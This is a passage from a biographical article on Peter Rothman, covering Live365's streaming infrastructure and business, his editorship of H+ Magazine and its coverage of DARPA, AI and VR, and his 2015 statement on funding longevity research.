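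He had a good case, because edge delivery works best when many people want the same few files, as with a popular film trailer. Live365 had a huge number of files and few listeners for most of them, so nearly all the copies would have sat unused. Four terabytes spread over the more than 30,000 stations that MacKay reported in June 2001 comes to only about 130 megabytes per station.

Rothman's other argument was weaker. He said everything on the network of Level 3, which connected the San Jose site to the internet, was "only one hop away" from everything else. That helped listeners whose providers were on the same network, but traffic to other listeners still had to cross at least one more network. With a single site, one serious failure could also silence every station at once.

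### An infrastructure company

Rothman's team thought of Live365, a website full of radio stations, as an infrastructure company and an aggregator of other people's programs. Live365 made almost none of what it carried, and Sanford, speaking to MacKay, compared the service to a potluck at which "the members are making the food, not us". Its stations came from more than 150 countries and included one run from a yacht off southern California and another belonging to the Canadian Arm Wrestling Association. The company supplied the stations' shared storage, servers, royalty payments and directory.

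Live365's streams used the internet's standard protocols, so any device with a connection could in principle play them, and Rothman wanted the service to be "everywhere that audio content is consumed". In 2000 the company put its directory on Kerbango, an early standalone internet radio. The following year it demonstrated streaming in a car and released a player for Pocket PC handheld computers. This was well before most people had mobile connections fast enough for music.

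### What became of Live365

Live365's service was originally free, but in September 2001 it began charging new broadcasters as royalties rose and advertising revenue fell. Streaming Media's *The Net/Net of Internet Radio* later reported prices from $9.95 a month, with larger packages for professional stations with more than 1,000 simultaneous listeners. Live365 also sold listeners a subscription with mp3PRO streams, which it advertised as CD-quality.

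Nanocaster was Live365's main server through the early 2000s, and later systems could also work with SHOUTcast and Icecast. Royalties were a harder problem than bandwidth. Under the standard US rates, a station owes a small fee each time a listener hears a song, so better compression doesn't reduce what it owes. Small stations paid reduced rates for years under a special arrangement, which expired at the end of 2015. Live365's investors withdrew, and the service shut down on January 31, 2016. Jon Stephenson, who ran another streaming company, bought what was left and relaunched it in 2017.

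### Fraud prevention and text analysis

It is unclear when Rothman left Live365. According to the biography in Stolyarov, he was later chief scientist of a "biometrics-based fraud prevention company". Biometrics identifies people by physical or behavioral traits, such as fingerprints, voice or typing rhythm, and a business can use it to check that the person using an account is its owner. The biography does not name the company or say which trait it measured. Rothman could have held the job at any time in the decade or so after 2001.

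By the time of the interview, in 2015 or later, Rothman was editor of H+ Magazine and was also researching how to analyze and visualize text for a consumer product that the biography does not name. This research was similar to his work on vrTrader, but text is harder to visualize than share prices because a program must first convert it into numbers, for example by counting how often certain words appear together. A share price is already a number and can directly set the height of an object on the screen.

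## Editing H+ Magazine

### The magazine before Rothman

Humanity+ published the first issue of H+ Magazine in October 2008 and hired R. U. Sirius to edit it. Sirius, whose real name is Ken Goffman, was best known for *Mondo 2000*, a magazine about computer culture. In his opening editorial, he wrote that he liked to test strangers by telling them he worked on a transhumanist webzine and waiting for a response. Nobody knew what he meant, including people who worked at Google and Microsoft, though mentioning the singularity or an end to aging sometimes brought "a glimmer of recognition".

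Sirius argued that this ignorance mattered because, without some wider view, the public would experience genetic engineering, advanced AI and much longer lives as "a series of isolated shocks". The magazine was supposed to show that these changes were arriving at about the same time and affecting one another.

The first issue was a PDF file laid out like a printed magazine, and it took an art director and two copy editors to produce. Sirius, the editor, said in io9's *Transhumanist Tech Is A Boner Pill That Sets Up a Firewall*, an interview from the launch, that the file had received more than 400,000 clicks and that about 95 percent of the response was positive. Both figures come from him, and clicks don't measure how many people read the issue. Even a small fraction of that number would have been a good audience for a magazine on a subject most people could not define.

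According to Anarchivism's wiki entry *H+ (Magazine)*, Sirius edited five issues in 2008 and 2009, one of which was also sold in shops as a print edition. Betterhumans LLC took over as publisher with the second issue. The magazine stopped on June 1, 2010, and returned on July 20 as a website, with Humanity+ as publisher again and Sirius still in charge. KurzweilAI's *H+ Magazine relaunches, published by Humanity+* (2010) quotes him as looking forward to "various formats that will emerge" in the months and years ahead, but the magazine no longer came out in complete issues.

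By the time Rothman arrived, H+ Magazine had changed from a quarterly to a website, which changed the editor's job. The editor of a quarterly can plan each issue in advance around a theme, a fixed number of pages and a closing date. Rothman needed a steady supply of articles with no closing date. Like Live365, the website depended on other people to keep sending in material.

### When Rothman took over

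Rothman became editor sometime between January 2012 and October 2015. *Cliff Joslyn on the Global Brain*, an interview that the magazine published on January 21, 2012, is listed in the US Department of Energy's research catalog with a note identifying the interviewer, Ben Goertzel, as the editor of H+. By October 1, 2015, the date of a statement on longevity research published in The Rational Argumentator, an accompanying biography identified Rothman as editor.

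Goertzel was probably Rothman's immediate predecessor. The Anarchivism wiki lists the chief editors after Sirius as Michael Anissimov, Rachel Haywire, Goertzel and "currently, Peter Rothman". If the list is in order, Anissimov and Haywire both took the job and left it within the 18 months between the relaunch and the Joslyn interview, which is quick but possible at a small nonprofit's website. The order is less reliable than the names, because the wiki doesn't date any of the editorships and gets other dates wrong. For example, it puts the second issue in fall 2009, after the third and fourth.

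How Rothman became editor is unknown. He may have written for the site first, like Goertzel, who contributed an article on robots to the first issue years before becoming editor.

### What the magazine printed

In October 2009, the writer John Madera quoted the magazine's description of itself in a blog post, *HERE is an interesting site* (Madera, 2009). According to that description, H+ covered longevity, performance enhancement, "self-modification", VR, the singularity and the combination of nanotechnology, biology, information technology and cognitive science. The magazine also promised creative work from a culture in which daily life and science fiction "seem to be merging".

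Rothman's call for contributions was much broader. According to his author biography, he wanted "great articles about the future of technology, humanity, the mind, society, and human culture", with no particular technology named. He probably needed more good articles than he was getting, since he put this appeal in a biography that readers of other websites would see.

*Biology is Technology*, published in h+ Magazine on February 15, 2015, illustrates the site's coverage in this period. It argued that DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for ambitious long-term research, had grown timid since funding the network that became the internet, but was now regaining its ambition. Regina Dugan, a former director, had told a congressional panel in 2011 that DARPA was no place for "dreamlike musings or fantasies". Under her successor, Arati Prabhakar, the agency had opened a Biological Technologies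 Office and then held a two-day event in the Silicon Valley area, where scientists, investors and futurists heard about its plans. The article called the new vision "fully transhumanist in its approach". It also suggested that so few people had noticed the new office because DARPA had announced it on April Fool's Day.

The event was promotional, and the article largely accepted DARPA's claims. It acknowledged that nothing from DARPA since the internet had affected society as much, but said this was "about to change". As of late 2026, nothing from the biology office has had an effect close to the internet's.

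The Center for Genetics and Society, a nonprofit wary of human genetic engineering, criticized the article's subject in *DARPA, Synthetic Biology and Human Germline Engineering*. It called the article "well-reported" but found the plans it described disturbing. The center dismissed DARPA's report on its technologies, published that March, as "basically a PR document". It feared secret, unaccountable research and, at worst, government scientists working on germline modification, meaning genetic changes that a person's children would inherit, though it had no evidence that DARPA was doing this. Its stronger point was about oversight. The magazine judged the program by what it might do for human abilities and paid little attention to who would supervise it, which is strange when the sponsor is a military agency.

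Neither the center nor the blog that reposted the article's opening names its author. Rothman, the editor and a former military contractor, is an obvious candidate, but this is a guess.

### Arguments about AI

From the start, the magazine had room for disagreement about AI. In his first editorial, Sirius promised "dissenting views, darker visions, irreverent humor, and quirky observations", and said that anything less would be dishonest. He told io9 that many transhumanists did not believe in the singularity at all and that he was "a bit on the skeptical side" himself, although he found Ray Kurzweil's argument self-consistent. Kurzweil holds that computing power keeps doubling through wars and depressions, and that medicine, as it becomes a branch of information technology, will speed up in the same way.

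Sirius also thought the movement had become more careful since the 1990s. As evidence, he mentioned the Lifeboat Foundation, a transhumanist-led group that monitored existential risks.

The magazine published both people who wanted to build advanced AI and people who feared it. Goertzel, who ran two AI companies, argued in the first issue for open-source humanoid robots. His example was the iCub, which a European research consortium had designed and whose plans anyone could copy or change. He worried that progress was too slow, and argued that industry, governments and universities were funding too little of this research and that shared designs would let more people work on it.

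For its July 2010 relaunch, the magazine ran an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky was already well known for arguing that a machine far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity if its goals were even slightly wrong. Within two years, Goertzel was editor.

All these examples predate Rothman's editorship, and how he handled the subject is less clear. His biography lists AI among his specialties, but the two of his articles that Stolyarov recommends are about headsets and mixed reality, and his longest available statement from these years is about research on aging. None of these shows whether he thought advanced AI was dangerous.

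### Headsets old and new

The two articles are "Retro VR — a brief review of some 1990s HMDs" and "Welcome To Mixed Reality". In the first, Rothman reviewed head-mounted displays (HMDs) from a market he had worked in.

Mixed reality places computer-generated objects in the user's view of the real world. Unlike the old VR helmets, it leaves the room visible, so the user can walk around, pick up a tool or talk to the person beside them. The magazine evidently covered the subject regularly, because Stolyarov's reading list also links to a collection of its articles on mixed reality.

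The obvious reason for the interest was Microsoft's HoloLens. Inside the Perimeter's *The promise, and pitfalls, of virtual reality* describes it as a single-user headset computer that combines holograms with data about the real surroundings. Rothman's AmberGL let several people share a virtual world in 1995, but without a view of the real room.

### The interview with Stolyarov

Stolyarov's video interview with Rothman is about how virtual worlds can help improve the physical world. It is undated, but its reading list includes a HoloLens link, so it is no earlier than January 2015. The biography beside it is identical to the one that accompanied Rothman's October 2015 statement, including the line about his current research on text. Stolyarov could have reused an old biography, but the interview most likely dates from 2015 or soon after.

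Judging by the reading list, the two men probably discussed what had changed since Rothman's first companies and why ideas that had failed to catch on then might work now. The list includes both VRML, the format that AmberGL could read, and WebGL, a later standard that lets a browser draw three-dimensional scenes without an extra program. It also includes a page of Rothman's photographs of early VR products and a link to the government awards that Avatar Partners won.

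Rothman had practical experience to draw on for the main question. In both vrTrader and the infantry project, the virtual world is useful because it helps the user act in the real one. The trader makes a better trade, and the soldier has already practiced the maneuver safely.

### Rothman on paying for longevity research

The fullest record of Rothman's opinions as editor is the statement of October 1, 2015, which he wrote for an online panel on International Longevity Day. Stolyarov hosted the panel with the Movement for Indefinite Life Extension, a campaign for research against aging. The panel discussed how life extension could become as popular as the "War on Cancer". Stolyarov read the statement aloud and asked the panelists to respond.

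Rothman objected to the question itself. He pointed out that the War on Cancer was really a law, the National Cancer Act, which President Nixon signed in 1971. It funded research, and in Rothman's view the popularity of the idea "had nothing to do with it". He therefore argued that people who wanted money for research on aging should lobby instead of trying to be popular. He proposed a political action committee, which raises money to influence politics, to make the case in Congress.

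He also disliked the war metaphor. A war needs an enemy, but in cancer the enemy is "our own DNA". A war on aging sounds like a plan to get rid of old people. Wars end in victory or defeat, while medical research continues after each success. Cancer is largely a disease of older people, so a war on aging would overlap with the war on cancer.

This went against the tone of the event. The Rational Argumentator's *How Can Life Extension Become as Popular as the War on Cancer?* (2015) includes the slides "Aging Research Needs Marketing", which Sven Bulterijs prepared for the panel.

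Rothman's account of 1971 is too simple. Supporters of the cancer bill ran newspaper advertisements, and after the advice columnist Ann Landers asked readers to write to their senators, hundreds of thousands of letters arrived. Public enthusiasm helped pass the law, but it worked because people had a specific bill to support. What happened fits Rothman's practical advice better than his own account of it does.

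Rothman's harshest words were for other transhumanists, whom he called "notoriously bad at marketing". His example was the Immortality Bus, in which Zoltan Istvan, a journalist and novelist, was touring the country as a presidential candidate. Rothman said the campaign had failed, and wrote that "weird, fringe causes do not attract funding". It drew crowds of fewer than six people. Its oddness attracted coverage from *Vice*, but he said it had not led any person or organization to fund research.

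Stolyarov, who read this out, disagreed. In a September 13 essay for The Rational Argumentator, he had endorsed Istvan while accepting that Istvan would almost certainly lose. He compared the campaign to those of Ron Paul, the libertarian who lost his 2008 and 2012 presidential runs but introduced many younger people to his ideas. Stolyarov argued that a candidate like Istvan could talk about subjects other politicians avoided, and that even a few thousand votes would show them that some people cared about those subjects. He hoped an informed public would then press the government to remove legal barriers to new treatments.

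Rothman judged the campaign by whether it had led anyone to fund research, while Stolyarov judged it by who had heard its message. Rothman's test is better for a campaign meant to get treatments developed, but he applied it early. The bus tour was still under way, the election was more than a year away, and research funding can take years to follow a change in opinion. He also gave no source for the size of the crowds, and he could hardly have known that no donor had been influenced.

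Stolyarov's side did not change its mind. At a US Transhumanist Party meeting in Las Vegas in October 2019, with Stolyarov as chairman, the organizers asked roughly 45 people for ideas that could have an impact like the Immortality Bus's.

Rothman ended by advising individuals to eat well, sleep enough, exercise and avoid junk food. He said transhumanists who did not do so were "not in a good position to talk to the public about longevity". He also advised people to volunteer and give money, although he called crowdfunding "a drop in the bucket" next to a US research budget that he put at $65 billion a year, without saying what that figure covered.

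Rothman criticized the movement's best-known campaign under his own name and title, at an event for its supporters. As the editor of an advocacy group's magazine, he could easily have praised the bus or said nothing.

### After 2015

The statement is also the latest dated evidence that Rothman was editor. It is unclear when he left the post, who followed him, or whether he has had a public role in transhumanism since. The magazine's publisher, Humanity+, is still active. On December 12, 2024, it announced that Edward Hudgens would replace Natasha Vita-More as executive director, with a new focus on education and "Optimal Transhumanist Politics". It is unclear whether H+ Magazine still publishes new articles.
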